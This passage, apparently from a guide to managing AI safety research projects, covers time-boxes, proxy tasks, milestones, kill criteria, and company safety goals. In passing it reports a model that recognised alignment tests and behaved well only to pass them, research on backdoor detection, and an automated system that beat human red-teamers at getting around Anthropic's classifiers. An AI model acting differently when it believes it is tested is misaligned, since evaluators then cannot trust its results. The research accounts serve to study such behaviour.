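In a comment under Perez's post, Sam Toyer, another AI safety researcher, questioned Steinhardt's method and argued for trying many ideas quickly. The method relies on ruling ideas out, and Toyer thinks it is hard, perhaps impossible, to show that an abstract idea in deep learning is wrong. In his view, the real aim is to find one insight that generalizes. He found Michael Bernstein's lecture slides on velocity easier to apply.

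Steinhardt puts a lot of weight on ruling things out. If a project has three steps and ten ways to do each, a researcher faces 1,000 combinations when the steps depend on one another, but only 30 options when they don't. He therefore looks for arguments that eliminate whole approaches at once. He once spent months trying different approaches to a problem before he noticed that they were all failing for the same reason, though he had the evidence within a couple of weeks. He doesn't count a feeling that something won't work as an argument, but he treats it as a good reason to look for one.

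Toyer is right that such arguments are scarce in deep learning. Nobody can prove that a type of training will never make models more honest, but researchers can rule out a narrower claim, as the word counter shows. Trying many approaches also helps less when they share a flaw. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), but ten attempts that rest on the same mistaken assumption are no more likely to succeed than one.

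Bernstein's advice is also closer to Steinhardt's than Toyer's comment suggests. In *Velocity in Research*, the Stanford lecture that Liu and Gillespie later adapted, Bernstein observes that nearly every project has a "swamp", a long period in which nothing seems to work. He therefore judges students by velocity, meaning how much ground they cover in a week, not the software planners' ratio. He would be delighted with a student whose many ideas all failed that week, because that student has high velocity despite making little progress, but disappointed with one who spent the week stuck on a single idea.

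Bernstein's students move quickly by doing only what they need to answer the week's question and faking or ignoring the rest. One of his own projects needed an algorithm to learn, over a few rounds, how a team works best. Before connecting it to real teams, his group simulated teams with rough numbers to see whether the algorithm would settle on an answer soon enough to be useful.

But the students first have to choose the week's question, which they do by risk. In the companion lecture, *Vectoring in Research*, Bernstein has them list their untested assumptions, rank them by importance and uncertainty, and work only on the top one. A question that would take much more than a week to answer is too broad. Steinhardt weighs risk against time in a single number, whereas Bernstein ranks by risk and then limits the time. The two methods would often lead to the same first test.

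Miranda (2026), in a draft post on this method, gives an example from language-model research. He and his colleagues suspected that sudden jumps in ability in larger models came from the way researchers scored them. If a task has five-digit answers and only perfect ones count, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3%, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will score 59%. Steady improvement can therefore look like a leap. To test this idea, which was the project's riskiest assumption, they changed one line of code to give partial credit and used a script to generate arithmetic problems, which they sent to an existing OpenAI model instead of training their own. They had a plot within a week, and the resulting paper won an award at a leading conference in 2023. Miranda chose this example of a good test because it worked, so it isn't evidence of how often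 such tests succeed.

Perez agreed with Toyer that speed helps, but said research on language models still offers so many easy results that a team should rarely be in a swamp. In his view, a stuck team has probably used up the easy results on its problem and should usually look for others elsewhere. Bernstein warns his students against switching projects like this. He says people typically switch after a week in the swamp because they think they have found a fatal flaw, and that the next project will have a swamp too.

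Perez's advice suits a team that would be happy with any useful result about language models. A team that chose its question because of a theory of change is less free to change topics. If a team studying test awareness switches to an easier topic, companies will still not know whether their models behave well only during tests.

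## Milestones, time-boxes and research sprints

Once a team has a question and has tested the riskiest parts, it needs to decide when to stop and review the work, and what it should have by then. People use the terms for this loosely. "We have a milestone on Friday" can mean that a report is due, a meeting is planned, or the team hopes to finish something. The table distinguishes between six terms, using as an example the twelve-week project on test awareness, in which the model has to beat the word counter by ten percentage points.

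| Term | Meaning | In the project on test awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | An observable state of the project, to be reached by a stated date | The team has 400 transcripts by the end of week 4 |
| Deadline | A date after which the work loses much of its value, usually set by someone outside the team | A conference stops accepting papers at the end of week 12 |
| Deliverable | What the team hands over | A paper and the dataset |
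| Checkpoint | A planned moment at which someone decides whether to continue, change or stop | The team meets its mentor on the first day of week 5 |
| Time-box | A fixed amount of time for an activity, followed by a checkpoint whatever the team has found | Three days to look for transcripts with fewer stock phrases |
| Research sprint | A short, concentrated period of work on one question | A weekend in which all three people collect 80 transcripts and see how well the word counter does |

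A milestone fixes the result and lets the time vary, while a time-box does the reverse. If a team plans to collect transcripts in four weeks and takes six, it reaches its milestone two weeks late. If a three-day search turns up nothing, it still ends after three days, and the team has to either use the transcripts it has or choose a different claim. Milestones therefore suit work the team knows how to do, and time-boxes suit work whose outcome nobody can predict. A team that sets a milestone of finding something interesting by Friday will probably either miss it or lower its standard for what is interesting.

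A checkpoint also needs someone with the power to change the project. If the mentor in week 5 doesn't have it, the meeting is only a status update.

### Milestones of activity and of knowledge

Collecting 400 transcripts is an activity milestone, because it marks work the team has done. A knowledge milestone marks something the team has found out, such as whether the model beats the word counter. A team can reach every activity milestone on time, from the dataset to the first draft, and still discover in week 11 that its claim is false.

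An activity milestone gives the team reason to change its plan mainly when the team misses it. Suppose the team has only 120 transcripts at the end of week 3. At 40 a week, it will need seven more weeks to reach 400. That leaves two weeks for experiments, analysis and writing instead of the planned five, which already included no allowance for overruns. The team should cut the scope straight away instead of waiting for the next scheduled meeting. A missed activity milestone should therefore lead to a decision about time and resources, while a knowledge milestone should lead to a decision about the project's direction, whatever the answer turns out to be.

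A knowledge milestone should be worded so that a negative answer also counts as success, as in "We know whether the model beats the word counter by ten points." If the milestone is instead "The model beats the word counter by ten points," the team can't control the result and may be tempted to keep rewriting the prompt until the model passes. Even with the better wording, some results leave the question open. With a margin of error of about six points, a measured gap of two points practically rules out a ten-point advantage, but a gap of seven could mean a true advantage anywhere from one point to thirteen. Halving the margin would take 1,600 transcripts, so the team should decide in advance what it will do if the result is inconclusive.

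The team planned four weeks for the dataset, experiments and analysis. If it overruns at the same rate as Brauer's research group, that work will take nearly seven weeks, which is late for a first decision about direction. The weekend check in the table gives the team an earlier knowledge milestone, because it shows whether the word counter leaves room for a ten-point gap.

### A long-term goal and a proxy task

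In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which starts from the observation that researchers easily fool themselves about whether they are making progress. The team says this happened in its own work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into readable parts, when it relied on technical scores that were hard to interpret.

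The method begins with a theory of change. Researchers use it to pick a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would leave people better prepared for very capable AI. This goal usually concerns future models, so researchers can rarely study it directly. Instead, they choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models.

The team's main example is test awareness. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with being tested and subtracted it, a technique called steering. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to roughly 8%.

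Here the North Star is to stop models from acting differently when someone tests them, and the proxy task is to suppress one such behaviour in a current model. Success is hard to verify because the subtracted pattern might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would itself have caused the 8%. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but says that anyone using the method has to check.

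The team judges a proxy task by whether success at it would be convincing evidence of progress toward the North Star. Sorting transcripts would be a poor proxy if the goal were to stop models from behaving differently under test, because even a perfect score would not help prevent that. It is a reasonable proxy for a more modest goal, such as knowing which models can tell when they are being tested.

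Even a good proxy can stop being useful if researchers pursue it too hard. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score very well on a set of test cases but miss real deception. The team recommends regularly asking how the proxy might differ from the real goal, and testing on different kinds of data. A proxy can also include artificial restrictions. To imitate a future in which people can't follow what an AI system writes, researchers might forbid themselves from reading a model's answers and let only a weaker model see them. The team would rather wait to pursue some goals. It considers deception in models that reason in numbers instead of words extremely important, but it doesn't know enough about what such models will look like to study them productively.

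### Focused and exploratory projects

In a focused project, the researcher chooses the proxy task at the start and lets it guide the work. Google DeepMind gives the example of Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whose MATS project the team supervised. They wanted to control what a model learns from training data with a misleading cue that can't be removed. Their proxy task was to stop a model from learning such a cue when every training example contained it, without changing the data. They went through several failed methods and several candidate datasets before they succeeded by blocking the parts of the model's internal activity that corresponded to the unwanted concepts. This method can also prevent emergent misalignment. The goal and the general form of the task stayed the same throughout.

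In an exploratory project, researchers follow their curiosity and use the proxy task at the end to check what they found. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, also at MATS, compared a reasoning model, trained to work through problems step by step, with the base model it came from. They noticed that the two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model also did this fairly well when they let it continue from "Wait". They suspected that it could already reconsider an answer but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the answers, with the reasoning model occasionally signalling it to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

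Google DeepMind allows researchers to choose the proxy task after they have an insight, as happened here. They then risk picking a test they already know they can pass. The combined model was a fair test because it was a new experiment that could have failed. A prediction of the form "if we change this, the model will do that" is enough, provided the researcher makes it before seeing the result.

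The team often recommends a mixed approach to less experienced researchers, in which they set a tentative proxy task, explore for a few days, and then keep or replace the task. The team worked this way on transcripts from the training of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with tentative tasks such as finding strange behaviour. It found the work much less productive before it had a goal in mind.

### The two-week time-box

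Exploratory projects need a time limit, and Google DeepMind aims for two weeks, a target it calls aggressive. During that time, researchers may follow their curiosity without thinking about proxy tasks, but every few days they should stop and ask what the main idea is and whether they are getting lost in details. When the time is up, they look for a proxy task, ideally with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one but want to continue, they may extend the time-box once, for another fixed period, and then they should move on.

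An appendix to the post gives a gentler version of this rule, in which readers can treat the two weeks as a check-in and continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress, as long as they make a conscious decision. In practice, this lets a team continue for as long as it has ideas, and researchers seldom run out of ideas. The strict version stops a team without a proxy task after four weeks, assuming the extension is as long as the original time-box. The strict version seems better for a junior team, especially since the team has to give up only its approach and can spend the next two weeks trying another one on the same problem.

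The best counterexample comes from the post. Jack Lindsey, who leads a team of five at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful for final validation but not much help along the way. He supervised a MATS project, led by Christina Lu, that began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal. They then found a pattern in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to this character, and could ask whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate. The strict rule would probably have stopped the project in week four, and Google DeepMind accepts that it might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the beginning.

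Google DeepMind answers that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and is often among the first to look inside a new model, where there is plenty to find. It says few readers are in that position. It also concedes that strict time limits may prevent some breakthroughs, and that its own team members disagree about how much undirected work to do.

The right length for a time-box depends on how quickly good directions show promise. Suppose a researcher has 24 weeks, one direction in five is good, and bad directions never look promising. If 60% of good directions show promise within two weeks and 90% within six, then twelve two-week attempts have a 78% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.88¹² ≈ 0.78), while four six-week attempts have a 55% chance (1 − 0.82⁴ ≈ 0.55). The two-week attempts do better even though they discard 40% of the good directions they try. But if only 15% of good directions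 show promise within two weeks, the chance of finding one with two-week attempts falls to 31%. With these numbers, two weeks is the better choice as long as about a third or more of good directions show promise in that time. The calculation favors short time-boxes because it assumes that the researcher has twelve directions to try and that switching between them takes no time.

A team can also count results instead of weeks. Someone who runs an experiment every night gets about ten results in two working weeks, whereas someone whose training runs take four days gets three at most. Google DeepMind says that work with slow feedback, such as designing new kinds of models, needs longer periods.

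The evidence for the two-week limit is the team's own experience. The team calls its histories of the MATS projects "stylised", and it doesn't report how many directions it dropped after two weeks or whether anyone later made one of them work.

### Research sprints

A time-box limits how long an activity may take, but people can do other work in the meantime. In a research sprint, they put everything else aside. The shortest kind is the weekend hackathon, where many small teams work in parallel. Apart Research, a nonprofit, runs AI safety hackathons in which teams write up a small project for judges, and it helps some teams continue afterwards. Mentors run longer sprints, often as a trial for both mentor and mentee. Nanda has used a two-week sprint, done in pairs, to help choose members of his MATS group.

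The term "sprint" comes from Scrum, a way of organizing software teams. A Scrum sprint lasts a month or less. The team agrees on a goal, chooses items from a list of wanted features, and finishes with a working version of the product, which it shows to the people who asked for it. The next sprint starts immediately. A research sprint usually stands alone, and its team may break up at the end of the weekend. A software team can also choose items it is fairly sure it can build, while a research team can only promise to try something. The closest equivalent in research is probably Google DeepMind's suggestion for hard problems, which is to try one approach after another for two weeks each.

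A weekend is too short for most newcomers to start from nothing. Perez expects a first-time researcher to spend 20 hours a week on preparation and meetings, which is roughly the length of a hackathon. Organizers can get around this by supplying a question, working code and access to models in advance. By the same estimate, a two-week sprint at 40 hours a week leaves about 40 hours for research.

Organizers tend to describe their results by counting participants, submissions and later papers. Participant and submission counts only measure activity, and sign-ups are a particularly poor guide, since one programme had 298 sign-ups but only about 15 participants. Later papers are better evidence, but most of the work on them happens after the event, and the strongest teams might have written something anyway.

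Prizes can also reward false positives. If 50 teams each look for an effect that doesn't exist, using a test with a 5% false positive rate, on average two or three of them will appear to find it. Judges will probably be more excited by those entries than by the 47 or so that found nothing. Anyone who continues a winning project should first repeat its main result on new data.

### Goals that organizations set in public

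AI companies also announce research goals with dates. These goals cover far more work than a single project, but they have the same weakness as a badly worded milestone if nobody can tell whether the company has reached them. An outsider needs a date, a definition of success and a way to check the result.

#### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new team to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people, and alignment means making sure it does what people intend. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

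OpenAI said in a footnote that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved. Companies rarely let outsiders judge whether a project has succeeded, though OpenAI didn't specify how many researchers had to agree. The plan was to develop a training method, validate the resulting model, and then test the whole process on deliberately misaligned models. None of these three steps had a date, so an outsider could not have called the project late before July 2027, however badly it was going.

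The team lasted about ten months. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both its leaders had left, and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Half a dozen anonymous sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra computing power. The team did publish research, including a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

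One source said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%, though a promise of computing power should be easier to check than a scientific goal. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still claimed to be on schedule. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people who knew the team's work talked to a journalist.

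The four years end in July 2027. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to safely reach aligned AI systems that fully improve themselves, so it evidently did not consider the larger problem solved.

#### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Since February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has required the company to keep a public list of dated safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The policy describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" on which the company will openly grade itself. Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will push forward work that needs several departments to cooperate and may conflict with commercial priorities.

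*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, also calls the goals non-binding. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is less patient with the distinction between goals and commitments because he thinks the policy's commitments don't bind the company either.

Anthropic archives the original wording and dates of completed or changed goals in *Previous goals*. The table shows the status as of 19 October 2026.

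| Goal | First target date | Outcome | What an outsider can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March | Anthropic's statement |
| Start one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two started by 2 April | Anthropic's statement |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, with costs | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" | Anthropic's statement and the old date |
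| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Published, with a June date | The document |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution, the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October | System cards and Risk Reports |
| Find ways around its own safeguards as well as outside testers can | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 | A summary of the results |

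The policy goal is the easiest to check because anyone can read the resulting framework and decide whether it is as ambitious as Anthropic promised. In it, Anthropic (2026) proposes, among other things, that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and engage external evaluators.

The archive also shows that Anthropic missed the original May date for the security inventory. Ten days before that date, the company moved it and explained that it had put the staff and resources on more general security improvements. The policy says the company will try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them. An outsider can't tell whether the team was behind schedule when the company moved the date.

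The goal on the Constitution is harder to grade. Anthropic says it kept the public text up to date and reported the results of its alignment tests, but admits that it tested its arguments less extensively than it had intended. It no longer routinely checks samples of its training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It then retired the goal without calling it met or missed. "Partly missed" would be a fair grade, and readers can reach it only because Anthropic published both the original wording and the admission.

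Anthropic had said in advance that it would measure success on the safeguards goal by comparing its own attempts to get around its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests, with those of people it pays to try. Its automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons (eight questions on each of three versions of the classifiers) and matched it in the other. The system took one to two days, while the humans took weeks or months. This is the most specific evidence for any of the goals, but Anthropic has published only a summary so far, and the comparison covered only biological weapons, although the goal also named chemical ones.

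Two newer goals require Anthropic only to publish something. The first is a policy proposal on independent evaluators, due on 15 December 2026. The second, due on 15 January 2027, is either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why Anthropic decided not to publish one. Outsiders will be able to tell on each due date whether Anthropic has met the goal, but the second is very easy to meet by publishing an explanation.

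#### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and warned that the company might fail completely to meet it. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

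Much of the published evidence is about how much AI is used. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that these figures show how much work OpenAI hands to agents but not how many researchers the agents could replace, so in the terms used above they are evidence of activity.

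OpenAI also reports that agents' success rate rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. An AI classifier judged success, on tasks where it could establish the outcome. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Interventions are compatible with the definition, since an intern works under direction, but the definition mentions a few days and these tasks would take a person a day at most. OpenAI doesn't give a success rate below which it would have declared the goal missed.

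Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) observes that OpenAI set and defined the goal, took the measurements and published its own assessment. OpenAI's claim may well be true, and the company discloses more about its methods and their limits than it had to. But if the intern had fallen short of the goal in September, nobody outside OpenAI could have shown it.

OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company could make this target checkable by publishing a set of research tasks and a pass mark well before that date, and letting an outside group run the test.

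## Kill criteria and the decision to stop

A kill criterion is a condition, written down in advance, under which a team will stop a project. It consists of an observable state, a date, and a named person who decides whether the project has reached that state.

Annie Duke, a former professional poker player, recommends kill criteria in *Quit* (2022), her book about when to give up. She told the Art of Manliness podcast that the best ones combine a state and a date. She credits the idea to Barry Staw, who studies why people often commit more to a plan after bad news about it. One of her favourite examples is the turnaround time on Everest. Climbers leave the last camp at about midnight, and anyone who hasn't reached the summit by 1 p.m. has to turn back, because they probably couldn't get down the dangerous southeast ridge in daylight.

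Drake's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit* gives a template for kill criteria: if by a certain date I have or haven't reached a certain state, I'll quit. A spending limit can replace the date. In the article, Duke gives the example of leaving the poker table after losing $2,000, and a research team could set a similar limit on computing. Duke also recommends a "quitting coach", someone outside the project who sees it more clearly. In a fellowship, this would usually be the mentor.

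Published examples don't always meet this standard. Wharton's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals* (2023), a short guide for managers based on Duke's book, suggests developing a product unless it misses certain benchmarks within two months. It also suggests pursuing a sales lead "unless I can't get an executive in the room". That rule has no date, so the seller can always hope the executive will come to the next meeting.

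### Stopping, pivoting, pausing and lowering priority

A team that stops a project ends work on the question and frees its people and computing resources for something else. If the team studying test awareness keeps its transcripts but switches to studying how to disguise a test, it has pivoted. If it sets the work aside until a more capable model comes out, it has paused. If it keeps working on the project for fewer hours a week, it has lowered the project's priority.

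A pause needs a condition for restarting. Without one, it is effectively an unannounced stop, and people may keep turning down other work because they expect to return.

Lowering a project's priority can be the worst choice, though it is tempting because nobody has to admit that anything failed. Perez estimates that a first-time researcher who gives a project 20 hours a week contributes almost nothing. Cutting such a researcher from 40 hours to 20 would therefore lose nearly all the progress while freeing only half of their time.

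Pivots can hide the fact that a project has failed. Shlegeris and Greenblatt, who work at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, say in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that when they give up a goal but continue the work for another reason, they try to keep track of the change. Greenblatt thinks interpretability researchers have changed their goals a great deal without saying so. Some once talked about decoding a whole model into understandable code, and he wonders whether they have given up on that, though he admits it was never clear what people meant. A team that pivots should write down the old question and why it dropped it, and set a new kill criterion. Otherwise it can avoid every criterion by changing the question just before the criterion applies.

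### A good criterion and a bad one

If the word counter sorts more than 90% of the transcripts correctly, no model can beat it by the ten percentage points that the project on test awareness claims. The team could therefore write:

> We will stop the project on Friday of week 3 if the word counter sorts at least 90% of 200 new transcripts correctly. Our mentor checks the figure and decides.

The team plans to collect about 100 transcripts a week, so by then it should have 100 to fit the word counter and 200 to test it. It also has time for the three-day search for transcripts with fewer stock phrases. A more cautious team might set the limit at 80%, since a model is unlikely to score 99%.

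Because the criterion says "continues only if", a late dataset also ends the project, unless the mentor agrees to a smaller one. Suppose the team had instead promised to stop if the word counter sorted at least 90% of 200 transcripts correctly. With only 120 transcripts on that Friday, the team could carry on because it hadn't been able to run the test.

A bad criterion for the same project would be "We will stop if it becomes clear that the model can't recognise tests." A team is unlikely to act on this. It has no date, so the team can always wait another week. After any poor result, the team can blame the prompt, the transcripts or the choice of model, and each explanation suggests one more experiment. If the model's lead over the word counter is three points one week and five the next, the team will think it is making progress, even though the margin of error is about six points. The people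 who decide whether the result is clear are also the ones who most want the project to work.

Duke describes a similar pattern among new PhD graduates who want a permanent academic job. Each temporary post feels like a step towards one, and this can go on for years. She suggests they look up how long it usually takes to get a permanent post and circle the date in the calendar when that time will be up.

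To find possible criteria, a team can hold a premortem, in which everyone imagines that the project has failed and suggests reasons. In an example from Wharton, a technology company did this for an aviation system, planned for the problems it could fix, and identified others that might be impossible to overcome. Problems that might be insurmountable make good kill criteria.

The date should come before the team has done much of the easy work. In an interview with Deloitte, Duke uses an example from Astro Teller, who runs Google's research lab X. Someone wants to earn money with a monkey that juggles flaming torches on a pedestal. If they build the pedestal first, they will find it harder to give up when the monkey won't learn to juggle. For the team studying test awareness, the pedestal might be an elegant website for browsing the transcripts.

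### What a pilot is worth

A hypothetical project would take 12 person-weeks and has a 30% chance of success. Success is worth 30 person-weeks, and failure is worth nothing. On average the project loses three person-weeks (0.3 × 30 − 12 = −3), so the team shouldn't do it.

Now suppose that the first two person-weeks are a pilot, and the team stops if the project fails it. The pilot passes 90% of good projects (those that would succeed) and 30% of bad ones. Out of 100 projects like this, 27 good ones and 21 bad ones pass, so the team spends the other ten person-weeks on 48 of them. The expected value rises to +1.3 (0.27 × 30 − 2 − 0.48 × 10). If the pilot passes 70% of bad projects instead, the value falls to −1.5.

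| | No pilot | Pilot passes 30% of bad projects | Pilot passes 70% of bad projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good projects finished, out of 100 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Good projects wrongly stopped | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad projects finished | 70 | 21 | 49 |
| Average cost, in person-weeks | 12 | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| Average return, in person-weeks | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Expected value, in person-weeks | −3 | +1.3 | −1.5 |

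The project becomes worth starting only if the pilot passes fewer than about 49% of bad projects, since a pilot that nearly everything passes rarely gives the team a reason to stop. The calculation assumes that the pilot's work counts towards the finished project. If the team has to redo it, the +1.3 falls to about +0.3.

Stopping a good project by mistake loses 20 person-weeks, the 30 it would have been worth minus the 10 it still needed. Finishing a bad one wastes 10. But with the better pilot, the team finishes seven bad projects for every good one it wrongly stops. Averaged over all projects, it loses 2.1 person-weeks to finishing bad ones and 0.6 to wrong stops. This team would therefore gain more from a pilot that catches more bad projects than from one that wrongly stops fewer good ones.

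After the pilot, the team should continue if the chance of success is above one in three (10 ÷ 30). A project with a 30% chance of success should therefore stop, even though almost a third of such projects would have worked. This may help explain Duke's observation, which Drake reports, that quitting on time usually feels like quitting too early.

The calculation so far values a person-week saved at one person-week, but the team may have something better to do with the time. The opportunity cost of a project is the value of the next-best project the team gives up to do it. Suppose the next-best project returns 1.5 person-weeks of value for every person-week spent on it. The original project, with the better pilot, takes 6.8 person-weeks on average and returns 8.1. The alternative would return 10.2 in the same time, so the team should choose it.

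The answer changes if the team has already run the pilot and the project passed. The chance of success is then 56% (27 ÷ 48), and the remaining ten person-weeks return 16.9 on average, compared with 15 from the alternative. The team should finish the project, even though it would have done better to start the other one. The team needs to know its next-best project to make this comparison, and Duke advises people to look for alternatives before they need them.

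No team knows these percentages for its own pilot. According to Wharton, expert poker players fold about 80% of their hands in Texas Hold'em, while amateurs keep their starting cards more than half the time. An expert has played thousands of hands and knows the odds, whereas a researcher may finish two or three projects a year, so the calculation is better for seeing which quantities matter than for setting an exact threshold.

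### Why decide in advance

The argument for writing kill criteria before a project starts has four premises:

1. People in the middle of a project are too lenient about bad news.
2. They can describe some of that bad news before it arrives.
3. If they have written down a condition and what they will do about it, they are more likely to stop when it occurs.
4. The time saved on bad projects is worth more than the good projects lost.

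Duke bases the claim about leniency on Staw's research on escalating commitment. She says he also found that knowing about the problem doesn't help much, and that asking yourself whether you would start the project today doesn't help at all. This casts doubt on the Wharton guide's additional recommendation to rerun the cost-benefit analysis at set intervals with what you know by then, which amounts to nearly the same question. Such a review is still useful for noticing changes outside the project, such as a rival paper or a new model.

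Deciding in advance which results would count as bad news is easiest when a project has a definite claim and a baseline, and much harder in exploratory work. "What is the Assistant?" had no hypothesis in its first month, so the researchers could have set a time limit but could hardly have named a result that should make them stop.

The evidence that written criteria change behaviour is thin. Duke says more Everest climbers obey the turnaround time than ignore it, but gives no figures. A climber who ignores it may die, while a research team that ignores its criterion loses a few weeks. The pilot shows that the fourth premise depends on the numbers.

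### Objections

Good ideas can look bad early on. A team that trained on too few examples and had promised to stop unless it saw a strong effect would have missed emergent misalignment. Steinhardt says people advised him against many of his most successful projects because they expected the projects to fail. It helps to base the kill criterion on something the project can't succeed without, such as room for improvement over the word counter, rather than on early signs of success.

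A very valuable result also justifies more persistence. In the invented example, a project that fails the better pilot still has about a 6% chance of success (3 ÷ 52). If success were worth more than about 173 person-weeks instead of 30, the team should continue anyway. But a team can convince itself of almost any estimate of what its result would be worth.

Before ruling out an approach, Steinhardt wants a solid argument for why it is doomed, because pessimism after a few failures rarely changes the odds by much. If he looks for a fatal flaw and can't find one, he often becomes more optimistic. But a kill criterion will often end a project without such an argument, since a missed date doesn't explain why the work failed.

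A team can stop a project without ruling out the approach. It only has to believe that its next ten person-weeks would be better spent elsewhere, whereas telling other researchers that the approach doesn't work requires the kind of argument Steinhardt asks for. A team that stops without such an argument should report which version it tried and leave open whether a better one would work.

Teams can also renegotiate their criteria. When a project fails its test, somebody will have a reason why the test wasn't fair, and sometimes it will be a good one. Duke complains that goals stay fixed while the world changes, and kill criteria have the same fault. A sensible compromise is to let the team change a criterion, in writing, only before it sees the result. Anthropic did something similar when, ten days before its security inventory was due, it moved the deadline and kept the old date public. It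 also helps to have an outsider make the decision. A mentor who proposed the question and will co-author the paper isn't really an outsider, so someone else's mentor might be a better choice.

The last objection is that switching projects has downsides. Nanda wants researchers to be ruthless about dropping less promising directions, but he warns that people who switch all the time without exploring anything properly will learn nothing. Switching also takes time. Suppose a team in a fixed-length programme would lose two of its ten remaining person-weeks to setting up a new project. It should continue its current project if the chance of success is above 27% (8 ÷ 30), instead of 33%.

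Perez worries less about this. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, he calls it "totally fine and great" to switch projects when returns diminish. He thinks researchers get tunnel vision and usually find plenty of exciting alternatives once they talk to other people. Much of the difference is due to opportunity cost. Perez works on language models, where he believes easy results are still common, so he expects the next project to be good. His advice is less convincing for a team whose next project would need months of preparation.

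Nanda adds that people need different advice, because some stick with a bad direction for too long and others never commit to any direction. A supervisor can often tell which problem a researcher has from their record. Someone with five unfinished projects probably needs to finish one, while someone who has spent a year on a single failing idea needs a set date for deciding whether to stop.

### Late stops and wrong stops

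Redwood's researchers have been unusually open about stopping late. In one project they tried to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, while a model was running. They began with complicated methods, some drawing on their interpretability research, then found that simple baselines did better. Greenblatt says they were slow to find this out, partly because the existing literature was unreliable. They could easily have written a kill criterion, such as continuing past week 4 only if their method beat the best simple baseline.

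In December 2022, Shlegeris and Greenblatt were running a training course in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal computations. They had already become more pessimistic about the field. During a week's break in the course, Shlegeris asked himself whether the field was as promising as they had believed when they started a year earlier, and decided that it looked a lot worse. The review seems to have happened because he had a free week, not because anyone had planned a checkpoint.

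They then looked for problems where studying a model's internals should work better than only observing its behaviour. A team that changes direction to correct one mistake can easily make another. Shlegeris considers their change a step in the right direction, but he regrets that they ended up studying very strange and abstract settings.

Steinhardt advised Redwood on an adversarial training project, in which researchers train a model on inputs designed to make it fail. A leading conference accepted the first paper. The team then tried simpler versions of the problem for several months, made less progress than it wanted, and stopped. Steinhardt thinks the team should have been able to make that decision after one or two months. He says part of the delay came about because the team didn't know the literature well enough and got stuck for a few weeks on what was essentially a known problem.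 He still thinks the problem was a good choice, and he argues that critics can make any ambitious failure look obvious in hindsight.

These are the researchers' own recollections, and all of them concern stopping too late. Accounts of stopping too early are much harder to find, but it isn't necessarily rare. Teams eventually see when they have continued for too long, but if they stop a good project, they usually never learn what it would have found. Advice based on researchers' regrets will therefore tend to favour stopping sooner.

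Emergent misalignment comes closest to being a case where somebody later noticed that stopping was a mistake. The insecure-code experiment was in a backlog of failed experiments, although it had failed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the idea. The researcher could return to it because it was still on the list. A team that stops a project should likewise record why it stopped and what would have to change for the work to restart.

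A large programme could estimate how often it stops projects that would have succeeded by letting a few continue after they miss their criteria, but this would take a lot of staff time. In the invented example, only about one in 17 projects that fail the better pilot would succeed, so the programme would have to spend about 170 person-weeks to expect one success.

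## A worked case: Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

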